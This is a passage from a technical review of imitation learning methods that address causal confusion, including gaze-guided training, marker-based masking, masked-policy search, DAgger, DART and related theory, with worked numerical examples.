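People tend to look at whatever they are dealing with, and an eye tracker can record this while they demonstrate. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use such recordings in *GABRIL*. For each frame they make a map with a bright spot where the expert was looking. They add fainter, wider spots for the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have seen and often look at things that are about to matter. They then make a second map, which shows how active the policy network's last image layer is at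 each location. The training loss is

L = L_cloning + λ · (average squared difference between the two maps),

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once training is over.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. With the previous action added to the images, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than cloning, compared with 11.3% for OREO and 17.9% for an earlier method that uses gaze to guide dropout. Combining GABRIL with the dropout method raised the improvement to 32.7%.

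These gains usually recover only part of the score lost to the planted cue. In Qbert, cloning scored 8,646 on the normal game and 3,597 with the cue. GABRIL scored 5,840 with the cue, recovering 44% of the loss. It recovered over 90% in Frostbite and none in RoadRunner. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator, on tasks they chose as likely to produce causal confusion. GABRIL improved on cloning in these tasks by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

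GABRIL assumes that changing a nuisance correlate never changes where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a policy is robust to such changes if its image features contain only the gaze map's information. But the gaze map alone isn't enough to choose an action, so the network they train keeps other information too, and the proof doesn't apply to that network. They also concede that the assumption can fail, since experts get distracted.

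Looking at something doesn't show that it influenced the action. Drivers glance at an accident on the other side of the road and carry on as before. A brake light on the dashboard might attract a glance because the driver has just braked, and the gaze map would then support the shortcut of braking whenever the light is on. Drivers also respond to things they aren't looking at, such as a movement at the edge of their vision. A gaze map also gives only a location, so if the expert looks at a traffic light, the map doesn't show whether its colour or its position mattered.

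The Atari results can't settle the question because the cue was in the training images but apparently not on the players' screens. The players couldn't have looked at it, so the assumption held automatically. A harder test would be to show players the cue, change it at random, and check whether their gaze moves.

### What the expert points out

Demonstrators can also say directly what matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that learns to pick up a cup which always stands next to a bowl. If the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the bowl, then "reach for the cup" and "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" predict the same actions, and so does any average of the two. In a linear model, the actions are U = DW, where D holds the recorded inputs and W the weights. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, some nonzero V satisfies DV = 0, so W + V fits exactly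 as well as W. More demonstrations of the same kind can't help. The brake light is an easier case, because in a few frames either the light or the pedestrian appears without the other.

In CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and gives spoken prompts such as "pick up the cup" while guiding the robot. Software finds these objects in the images and blacks out the rest. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation has to match the positions of the markers. Another network then learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor prompts.

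Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat. During training, a tomato can always stood near the vegetables and a sauce bottle near the meat, but the tests broke this pattern. Across the four tasks, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two other methods. One of those methods, Task-VIOLA, succeeded less than 15% of the time even though it received outlines of the right objects. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because it also received the whole image, so it still had to learn what to ignore.

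In a study, ten volunteers each taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with the markers and prompts and once without. With equal teaching time, CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and plain cloning in about 40%.

Less confusion doesn't explain all of this gain. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues say the marker readings made the robot more precise. In simulation, with 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle of the table, where no demonstration had placed it, while the other methods did so less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images that gave the block's position in random layouts, so it had more practice at locating blocks.

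Naming an object is better evidence than looking at it, because the demonstrator means to say that it matters. Dai and colleagues note that people may still forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. If they forget an essential object, CIVIL blacks out a real cause, the error that conservative masking avoids. A correlate can also remain visible inside an object that the demonstrator names. In another robot task, pulling a bowl across the table, the bowl held a plastic eggplant in every demonstration, so a box drawn around the bowl would include the eggplant.

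### Which methods find causes?

A method that finds the causes of the expert's actions should give a different answer if the expert responds to different features. Randomising the starting state comes closest to meeting this standard because it tests the expert's behaviour under an intervention, though it can only rule features out. ICIL finds features that stay stable across environments, and these match the causes only if every feature that merely correlates with the expert's actions varied between environments. Chen and colleagues' search finds features that help the robot earn reward, whether or not the expert used them.

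GABRIL and CIVIL rely on a person to indicate which features the expert responds to. This can work well, but neither method checks that information by changing a feature and watching how the expert responds. OREO does not identify causes and only discourages the policy from relying on shortcuts. It is the only one of these methods that needs just a single set of ordinary recordings, so someone who has nothing else may get a better policy but won't learn which features the expert was responding to.

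## How do targeted interventions find the features the expert responds to?

Recordings of ordinary driving rarely show a pedestrian without the brake light on, but an engineer can create situations that do. De Haan and colleagues build on this idea by first training one policy that can act with any chosen set of features hidden. They then search for the right set to hide, either by asking the expert about a few situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward. Both searches count as interventions because the learner's actions, rather than the expert's, now determine whether the brake light is on.

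### One policy for every set of features

A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 hides it. With two features, the pedestrian and the light, there are four masks. Each mask represents a hypothesis about which features the expert responds to, so (1, 0) means that the driver responds only to the pedestrian. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, and training a separate policy for each soon becomes impossible as n grows.

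De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover them all:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X is the list of features, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the square brackets join the results into one longer list. The multiplication sets every hidden feature to zero. The network also receives the mask because a zero for the light could otherwise mean either "off" or "hidden". Training uses random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the features that remain.

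After training, changing the mask changes the policy. Under (0, 1) the network brakes when the light is on, and under (1, 0) it brakes for pedestrians. Under (0, 0) it can use only how often the driver brakes.

The recordings aren't enough to choose between these policies. In principle, a well-trained network predicts the demonstrations at least as well with more inputs as with fewer, so the mask (1, 1) will have the lowest error or tie for it. Driving with (1, 1) amounts to ordinary dropout, which hides features during training and uses all of them afterward. De Haan and colleagues compared against this to check whether the search helps.

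### Asking the expert where the policies disagree

To use an expert, de Haan and colleagues let a mixture of the masked policies act and save the states it reaches. A program then picks out the states where the policies disagree most, using the score

D(X) = E_G[D_KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))],

where π_mix is the average of the policies over all masks, and E_G is an average over masks too. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms using the first set of probabilities as weights. It is zero if the two sets are the same.

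Suppose there are only two policies, one that responds to the pedestrian and one that responds to the light. In a frame with a pedestrian and the light on, both brake with probability 0.9. Their average is also 0.9, so the score is zero, and the expert's answer would not help choose between them. In a frame with a pedestrian and the light off, one brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the score is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The program would show the expert this frame, and if the expert brakes, the policy that responds to the light is wrong.

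Such frames are rare in the demonstrations but common when a light-following policy drives, so nobody has to rewire the dashboard.

The expert only names an action, so the program infers which feature mattered by checking which mask's predictions best fit the expert's answers. It uses the answers to choose a mask, not to retrain the network, so it can score many masks with one small batch of answers. In a 2018 workshop version of the work, de Haan and colleagues point out that only computing time limits the number.

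### Scoring the policies by reward

Sometimes no expert is available, or it would be too dangerous to put a human driver in the situations a half-trained policy gets into. The alternative is to choose a mask, let the policy act for a whole episode and record the total reward, called the return. De Haan and colleagues treat the probability that a mask is right as proportional to the exponential of its return. They don't need to know which moments earned the reward.

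MountainCar has three features, including the planted one, and so only eight masks. Trying them in random order finds the right one after about four runs on average. An Atari game with 30 features has more than a billion masks. To avoid trying them all, de Haan and colleagues assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the return, whichever other features the mask keeps. The estimated return is then ⟨w, G⟩ + b, where w holds one weight per feature, ⟨w, G⟩ is the sum of the weights of the features that mask G keeps, and b is a constant. They call this a linear energy model, and with 30 features it has 31 numbers to estimate.

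Here is a made-up example with one run of each mask:

| Pedestrian | Light | Return | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Hidden | 10 | 8.25 |
| Kept | Kept | 2 | 3.75 |
| Hidden | Kept | 0 | −1.75 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 1 | 2.75 |

The masks that keep the pedestrian average a return of 6, and those that hide it average 0.5, so the pedestrian's weight is 5.5. The masks that keep the light average 1, and those that hide it average 5.5, so the light's weight is −4.5. The fit gives w = (5.5, −4.5) and b = 2.75. The estimated return for each mask is off by 1.75, but the best mask still has the highest estimate.

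In the full algorithm, all the weights start at zero, so every mask is equally likely. After each episode, linear regression refits the weights to all the returns so far. The next mask keeps feature i with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and τ is a temperature that controls how much the search explores. With τ = 1 and the weights in the example, the mask would keep the pedestrian 99.6% of the time and the light 1.1% of the time. At the end, the algorithm returns the most probable mask, which keeps only the features with positive weights, in this case the pedestrian.

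(The same regression serves for expert queries, with prediction error in place of return. The printed algorithm then favours masks with a high estimated error, which would select the worst one, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the sign.)

### When features don't add up

The linear model can fail when the usefulness of one feature depends on whether the policy also uses another. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, either of which is enough for good driving, but the policy brakes erratically when it uses both. The return is 10 with either sensor alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Keeping the first sensor raises the average return from 5 to 6, and so does keeping the second. The fit is therefore w = (1, 1), with b = 4.5. This gives an estimated return of 6.5 with both sensors and 5.5 with one, so the search selects the mask that keeps both, even though its actual return is only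 2.

More episodes may correct this. The algorithm would run the bad mask more often, and the mask's low returns would pull the weights down, perhaps until one sensor's weight turned negative. But the algorithm doesn't check whether this has happened before it stops. A model with an extra term for every pair of features could represent the clash directly, but for 30 features it would need 435 more weights, and so more episodes.

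De Haan and colleagues defend the assumption that features act independently by arguing that the search ends with a single mask anyway. This shows that the model can represent the right mask once the search has found it, but not that a linear fit will rank that mask first.

### Results on the test tasks

The assumption worked well enough on MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of episodes, the selected policies earned nearly as much reward as policies trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues also inspected the selected masks and found that, in both tasks, the masks kept the true causes and hid the previous action. Dropout improved on plain cloning, but clearly less than the search did.

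Hopper was the harder test, with 16,384 possible masks over its 11 original features and three planted ones. In the workshop version, the search succeeded only with the linear model. When de Haan and colleagues ranked the Hopper masks by how well they explained the demonstrations, masks that kept planted features ranked highest and the correct mask came 743rd. That is well above average, but the demonstrations alone were far from enough to identify the correct mask.

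Expert queries also found the correct masks on both tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger needed, though final rewards were somewhat lower than with policy execution. They were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward, since two different policies can both be optimal. In Pong, for example, a player can often move the paddle now or a moment later and still hit the ball. A policy that often disagrees with the expert may therefore play better than one that nearly always agrees but misses the ball.

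Searching by reward improved on the confounded policy in the games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy trained without the planted symbol. Dropout helped only in UpNDown.

For Pong, de Haan and colleagues also checked what the selected mask hid. They encoded a frame as a list of features, replaced the hidden ones with random values and turned the result back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the planted digit changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask that hid the same number of features, the ball and paddles changed a lot. This comparison is better evidence than the score alone that the search had separated causes from the correlate.

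### The comparison with GAIL

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) rewards the learner when a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The planted previous action hardly affected GAIL, but on Hopper GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the performance that the mask search reached in tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues didn't run GAIL on MountainCar, because standard versions don't handle a choice between separate actions such as "push left" and "push right".

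The planted action probably did so little harm because a policy that merely repeats itself soon behaves unlike the expert, and the second network then gives it little reward. GAIL also ended up with more reward on Hopper than the expert-query search did. So practice alone can match the search's result on this task, but searching over masks requires less practice, which saves time and wear on a real robot.

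The comparison reverses with images. GAIL never rose above chance on the three Atari games. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced OREO, also reports that GAIL had almost no success on most of six confounded games, even after 20 million steps of practice.

### Getting separate features from an image

Masking single pixels would be useless, since no pixel corresponds to the ball or the digit. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore used a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises the amount of information in the list, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty tends to disentangle the numbers, so that one might track the height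 of the ball and another the planted digit. De Haan and colleagues then applied the masks to these numbers.

De Haan and colleagues trained the β-VAE on a mix of expert and random play so that it could also encode screens the expert never reached. Judging by eye, they chose the smallest encodings that still gave good reconstructions, which were 30 numbers each for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Even without the planted digit, policies that used these numbers scored lower than policies trained directly on the images. The unconfounded policy that the search matched in Pong was one of these weaker policies.

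One test of whether separate features matter applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's position, velocity and previous action, producing three new numbers that each mix all three. In a simpler case, rotating position and previous action by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, up to a scale factor. Hiding the sum leaves the difference, which still depends on both, so no mask can remove the previous action and keep the position.

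| Search | Reward with separate features | Reward with mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of policy execution | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Each time step counts for one point, so with the features mixed, the policies took 8 more steps to reach the flag in one case and 25 more in the other. A rotation is a deliberately bad case, though. In the workshop version, de Haan and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn the MountainCar state into ten numbers, with no guarantee that it would separate the previous action from the rest. The search still found a policy that performed as well as one trained on the true, unconfounded state.

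Chen and colleagues, who argue that disentangling is unnecessary, ran the same reward-based search directly on their 153,600 image features, with partial rewards for touching and lifting the red cube. The search found a mask that worked much better than a random one, but it used 50 episodes, and 50 returns can't determine that many separate weights. The sign of any single weight is therefore weak evidence of whether that feature is a cause.

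Chen and colleagues also report that the policy succeeded in only 2% of trials when it used all its features. They suspect that a lack of training on the full set contributed. Their training kept each feature with probability one half, and with so many features, practically every training mask kept within 1% of half of them, so the network was never trained on anything like a full set. The low success rate therefore doesn't prove how harmful the irrelevant features are.

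### An attempt to reproduce the Atari results

The code that de Haan and colleagues released covers only MountainCar, so the OREO researchers had to rebuild the image version for their comparison. They first trained policies on a fixed β-VAE, and these predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* suggests that a representation good enough to reconstruct a screen may still lack the information needed to choose an action. For instance, a ball of a few pixels barely affects the reconstruction error, even though the game depends on it.

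Training the β-VAE to also predict the expert's actions raised accuracy. This may have made the later search harder, because it favours preserving anything that predicts the action, including the planted digit. On six confounded games, a search of 100 episodes then improved the scores slightly, but OREO still did better on most of them without interacting with the environment.

This counts against the method on images, but it isn't an exact replication. The OREO researchers gave the policy one frame at a time where de Haan and colleagues gave it two, and a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The two groups also used demonstrations from different experts. On ordinary Pong, with no digit on the screen, the rebuilt method without a search averaged −19.8, when the worst possible score is −21. Plain cloning from the same single frames scored 3.7, so the features or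 the random masks must have badly hurt the method's play for reasons unrelated to causal confusion.

### What a high return shows about the expert

De Haan and colleagues say they validated their method in synthetic settings simpler than the real ones that motivated it. They had added the nuisance correlate themselves, so the correct mask always hid that correlate and nothing else, at least if the encoder had kept it separate. Real correlates often also carry information the policy needs. A driver uses the car's speed to decide when to brake, but the speed also reveals whether the driver was braking a moment ago, and a mask can only keep it or hide it. The search also returns one mask for the whole task, so if a driver checks the mirror only before changing lanes, the policy still has to receive the mirror's view all the time.

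Choosing masks by return can also select features the expert ignores, because return measures how useful a feature is to the learner. Suppose a car has a warning lamp that comes on whenever a pedestrian steps out, and the driver never looks at it. A network that struggles to spot pedestrians would drive better with the lamp, so the search would keep it. This is a good result if the goal is only a car that brakes, but it gives the wrong explanation of why the driver brakes, and the policy will fail in a car whose lamp is broken. The expert-query search could in principle catch the mistake if it happened to show the driver a situation in which the lamp was on with no pedestrian ahead, or off with one there.

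Running the policies is also risky. The reward search spares the human driver from dangerous situations, but the car still encounters them, and in the early episodes it will sometimes drive with the pedestrians masked out. In practice, the search therefore requires a simulator or a task where failure does little harm.

### Asking what matters

In their expert queries, de Haan and colleagues ask the expert what they would do, and the program infers the relevant features from the answers. Later researchers have mostly tried to identify the features more directly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues record the expert's gaze because they consider it far too expensive to ask at every time step what the expert is responding to. Dai and colleagues review older methods that had people pick the relevant factors from a list, rate how strongly a feature was present in each example, or give extra demonstrations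 that vary one feature at a time. They chose markers and speech instead, because people find it hard to put numbers on features and extra demonstrations are tiring.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the features the expert responds to. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and a state of 19 numbers describes where everything is. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model receives the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a mask that marks which numbers matter, which in this example are the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

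The robot doesn't clone the actions. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated path a good choice, and then picks the path with the highest reward. To apply the mask, Hwang and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss:

L = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

For each number that the language model marked as irrelevant, L_mask adds random noise to that number alone and penalises any change in the predicted reward. If the language model marked the table's position as irrelevant, L_mask therefore penalises a reward function that depends on it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

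This approach is indirect because language models make mistakes. If the mask set the irrelevant numbers to zero, as in de Haan and colleagues' network, one wrong zero would remove a real cause altogether. With a penalty, the reward function can still use the number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence for it.

Masked IRL also handles vague instructions. If the user says only "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the demonstrator was avoiding. If several answers fit, Masked IRL trains on all of them. In simulation and on a real robot arm, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

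The language model's common-sense reading of the instruction is weaker evidence than an answer from the expert. Suppose the demonstrator keeps the hot coffee away from both the laptop and the person, but only thinks to say "Stay away from the laptop." The mask would mark the person's position as irrelevant, and training would then discourage the robot from taking it into account. An expert who saw the robot's planned path could correct this with a single answer.

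These later methods all collect gaze, markers or masks for every demonstration, rather than using disagreement between candidate policies to choose what to ask. De Haan and colleagues' disagreement score could in principle select the few features worth asking a person about, such as the one whose removal changes the robot's path most.

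## How does labelling the learner's own states break false correlations?

The expert-query search of de Haan and colleagues uses the expert's answers to choose between policies it has already trained. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published eight years earlier, uses them as new training data. It can cure causal confusion without a causal graph, masks or a search for causes, because the learner's own driving produces frames in which the brake light and the pedestrian point to different actions, and the expert labels those frames.

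### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset and repeats five steps for N rounds:

1. Mix the expert and the learner. At each time step of round i, the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the current learner chooses it.
2. Let the mixture carry out the task one or more times, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, including the ones where the learner was in control.
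4. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.

At the end, the algorithm returns whichever round's learner did best in validation.

The first round usually has β₁ = 1, which makes it ordinary behavioral cloning. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The policies are mixed because early learners make many mistakes, and on their own they may fill the dataset with states that a better learner would never reach.

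The learner's action determines what happens next, but only the expert's action goes into the dataset. If the learner stops the car for no reason, the dataset gains a frame of a stopped car on an empty road with the label "drive".

### Why the shortcut stops working

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the driver brakes in 100 of 1,000 demonstration frames. The rule "follow the brake light" is wrong on 20 frames, and "follow the pedestrian" is wrong on 30 because pedestrians are hard to spot. Cloning therefore selects the brake-light rule, which has fewer errors.

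Now the learner drives, with the expert taking an occasional turn. The expert brakes for a pedestrian and the light comes on. The learner then takes over and brakes because the light is on. Its braking keeps the light on, so it continues to brake after the pedestrian has gone. This produces 200 frames with the light on and no pedestrian, and the expert labels all of them "drive".

| Rule | Errors in 1,000 demonstration frames | Errors after adding 200 learner frames |
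|---|---|---|
| Follow the brake light | 20 | 220 |
| Follow the pedestrian | 30 | 30 |
| Never brake | 100 | 100 |

The next round of training favours the pedestrian rule, which now errs on 2.5% of frames, compared with 18.3% for the light rule. Eleven of the new frames would have been enough to reverse their ranking.

If the light was on in 100 of the original frames and the driver was braking in 90 of them, p(brake | light on) was 0.90. Adding 200 frames in which the light is on but the expert's label is not "brake" lowers it to 90/300, or 0.30. The correlation weakens because the light in the new frames shows what the learner did a moment ago, not what the expert did. The learner's driving is therefore a kind of intervention on the light, but an imperfect one, since the learner's actions may also depend on the road.

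DAgger improves the policy but doesn't identify the features the expert responds to. We also can't tell from its success whether the original fault was causal confusion, because the same 200 frames fill a gap in the training data.

### What the guarantee covers

The theory behind DAgger comes from online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy each round, learns how well it did, and chooses again. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average error of policy π on the states from round i, and let π̂ᵢ be the learner in that round. The average regret after N rounds is

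γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π).

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy in the class, chosen in hindsight and tested on the states from all the rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if γ_N shrinks to zero. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic.

If we ignore the expert's share of the driving, the average error of the N learners, each on the states it reached itself, is ε_N + γ_N. At least one learner must do as well as the average, so DAgger produces a policy whose error in its own runs is at most ε_N + γ_N. Cloning leaves this error uncontrolled. Ross and colleagues show that γ_N falls to order 1/T after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task length T, given unlimited runs per round. The linear bound from earlier in the report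 then limits the extra cost to uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the cost of one mistake.

But ε_N may be large. If the network can't detect pedestrians, the best rule left in the table is "never brake", with an error of 100/1,200, or 8.3%. DAgger would then have no regret, even though the car would hit pedestrians.

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, also point out that the guarantee compares the learner with one fixed policy on the average of all the rounds, including rounds with states that only a bad early learner would reach. A car that follows lanes well but avoids collisions poorly could meet this standard. They propose measuring "dynamic regret", which compares each round's learner with the best policy for that round's states. Dynamic regret is harder to keep low, and they cite a proof that DAgger may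 never settle on a policy with low error. Their own conditions for convergence include the requirement that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the states it visits.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so neither analysis strictly applies to most current policies. Lee and colleagues note that such methods often work well with neural networks anyway.

### The first tests

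Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, using linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a floating track that the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 frames. Cloning did not improve with more laps because the laps were nearly alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that builds up a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

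In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The score was the distance travelled per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert stopped controlling Mario after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the small difference arose because an early learner without the expert's help spends much of its time stuck in one place, which produces many copies of the same frame.

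Cloning stagnated at a much lower score because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no demonstration showed Mario standing right next to one. That missing data could explain the failure, but the inputs also included Mario's last six actions, so a policy that had stopped jumping could have been repeating its own recent actions. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

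The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. A model that read each letter separately got 82% right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the model's own guesses for the previous letter, reached 85.5%. The gain was smaller than in the games, where a mistake changed much more of the next input.

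### When the new labels don't help

The method fails if the learner never reaches the states that would reveal the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues construct a task with one state that would immediately show which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, and neither does DAgger's learner, because it imitates the expert and doesn't explore. An algorithm that deliberately steers to that state can identify the expert's policy after a few episodes, however long the task is.

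The correlation may also survive in the learner's runs. The brake light is easy to deal with because the learner's own actions switch it on and off, but the book-pulling robot described earlier could not change the white background it associated with a horizontal pull. If it practised in rooms where that pairing still held, the expert's labels would confirm the shortcut. DAgger would help only if the robot also practised in rooms where the pairing did not hold.

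Poor labels are a practical problem when the expert is a person. Someone who labels a steering angle while the learner drives can't feel the car respond, so they can't tell whether they are turning too far. Spencer and colleagues describe this as cognitively demanding control under time pressure and without feedback. Switching control between the person and the learner at every step is no easier, because the system can start to oscillate.

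Random labelling errors do limited damage in the brake-light example. If the expert wrongly labels w of the 200 new frames "brake", the light rule is wrong on 220 − w frames and the pedestrian rule on 30 + w, so the pedestrian rule makes fewer errors as long as w is below 95. Systematic errors are worse, because a person who sees a stationary car may assume it stopped for a good reason and label most of the frames "brake".

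Finally, the learner may not observe what the expert responds to. New labels can then teach the learner to stop relying on the light without giving it a better cue, as the "never brake" rule shows. The next section covers experts with private information.

### Disturbing the expert instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during demonstrations, so the robot reaches unfamiliar states while the expert stays in control. When the robot drifts off course, the expert steers it back, and the dataset records the action the expert intended. This avoids letting a half-trained policy control the robot and asking an expert to label the resulting run.

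The noise should resemble the errors the trained robot will make. DART therefore collects some demonstrations, trains a policy, and measures how its actions differ from the expert's. With several motors, these differences form a covariance matrix Σ̂, which records how large the errors are for each motor and which errors occur together. The next demonstrations use Gaussian noise with covariance

Σ = α Σ̂ / (T · tr Σ̂),

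where tr Σ̂ is the total variance across the motors and α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run of T steps. The policy's errors determine the pattern of the noise, and α determines its size.

Noise of this kind would also break the brake-light shortcut. If the noise flips the brake pedal at random in a fraction q of time steps, the light rule's errors rise from 20 to about 20 + 960q per 1,000 frames. The light rule then makes more errors than the pedestrian rule once q exceeds about 1%. This is a cleaner intervention on the light than DAgger's, because the flips don't depend on the road. However, small disturbances keep the data close to the expert's path. The data would include the light coming on for a moment on an empty road, but not a car that had been stuck there for a minute.

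DART matched DAgger's performance on four simulated walking and running tasks, and it needed only a third of DAgger's computing time on the hardest one, a humanoid with 17 motor controls. The expert's reward fell by only 5% when noise was added to its demonstrations, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise that was equally strong in every direction and not fitted to the policy's errors worked badly.

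Laskey and colleagues also ran a small study in which four people taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Cloning succeeded in 49% of tests and DART in 79%. With a larger α, DART's success rate fell to 72%, possibly because the noise made the robot too hard to control.

Their proof is weaker than their experiments. It shows that noise lowers an upper bound on the covariate shift, but without noise that bound is infinite, so any finite value is an improvement. They also acknowledge that noise doesn't help if the robot can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

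DART still makes the expert work with a disturbed robot, and someone has to guess α. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) instead adds noise after the expert's corrections have been recorded. It starts from HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the expert watches the learner, takes over when something goes wrong and hands back control once it is safe. A program then shifts the recorded states by random amounts and generates a smooth path from each shifted state back to the recorded one. These paths become extra training data.

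Wang and Kantor choose the size of the shifts using a property of diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If the policy starts instead from the expert's recorded action with a little noise added, the result stays close to what the expert did. Adding more noise moves the result towards what the policy would have done alone. They run the policy in simulation at 13 settings between these extremes and extrapolate to the error it would settle at with no guidance from the expert.

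In a simulated task where a flat, three-jointed arm reaches through clutter, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 79.9% after one round of corrections to 87.3% after five, and the calibrated version's rose from 82.0% to 89.3%. The calibrated noise added an average of 2.8 percentage points over the rounds. It did as well as the best fixed noise level, which Wang and Kantor could find only by trying several. In a more realistic simulation of reaching an engine lever, HG-DAgger succeeded in 57.4% of trials after one round and the calibrated version in 68.8%. After two rounds the rates were 58.1% and 63.4%, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the later advantage is uncertain. The expert in both tasks was a planning program, and the method has not yet been shown to help human teachers.

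In the engine task, the program changes the recorded joint positions but reuses the original camera image, so any nuisance correlate in the image stays matched to the original scene. This method would probably do little to remove a shortcut like the brake light. DART avoids the problem because the disturbance really happens and the camera records its effects.

### Is interaction needed at all?

When the policy class includes the expert's policy, cloning can match interactive methods. For deterministic experts, the proof by Foster and colleagues relies on the fact that the probability of the learner and the expert disagreeing at some point in a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because both would produce the same run until their first disagreement. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate how many of the learner's own runs will include a departure from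 the expert.

Queries can't improve on this in general. Their example is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least order T/n after n runs, with or without queries, even when the expert can recover from any mistake by losing one unit of reward.

The result doesn't apply to the frame count above, because neither rule matches the driver in every frame. If the class contained a policy that did, cloning would find it with enough demonstrations, and the 200 extra labels would be unnecessary. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues mostly gave the learner the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They expect interaction to help in practice, but for reasons specific to each problem.

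One such reason is how we count the data. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, but an interactive learner can request labels for single states. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* analyses STAGGER, a version of DAgger that requests one label at a time.

The guarantee in this 2024 paper is better than the one for cloning if an interactive label costs much less than R/μ times the price of a label in an ordinary demonstration, where R is the largest total reward and μ is the most reward that one mistake can lose. If R is 100 and μ is 5, R/μ is 20, so an interactive label could be worth buying at several times the price of an ordinary one. In the paper's experiments, STAGGER matched or exceeded cloning with half as many labels.

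A more basic reason is that queries change what the learner's network must be able to represent. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, including Foster, 2026) proves that, for a learner with queries, it is enough to be able to represent the expert's value function Q(x, a) rather than the expert's policy. Q(x, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state x and then letting the expert continue, and it can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a driver may follow a complicated habit when choosing between two equally fast lanes. A policy that copies the driver has to reproduce the habit, but the value function only has to give both lanes the same value.

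The proof starts from an identity for the learner's shortfall in reward:

shortfall = Σₜ E[ Σₐ (π_E(a | x) − π(a | x)) · Q(x, a) ].

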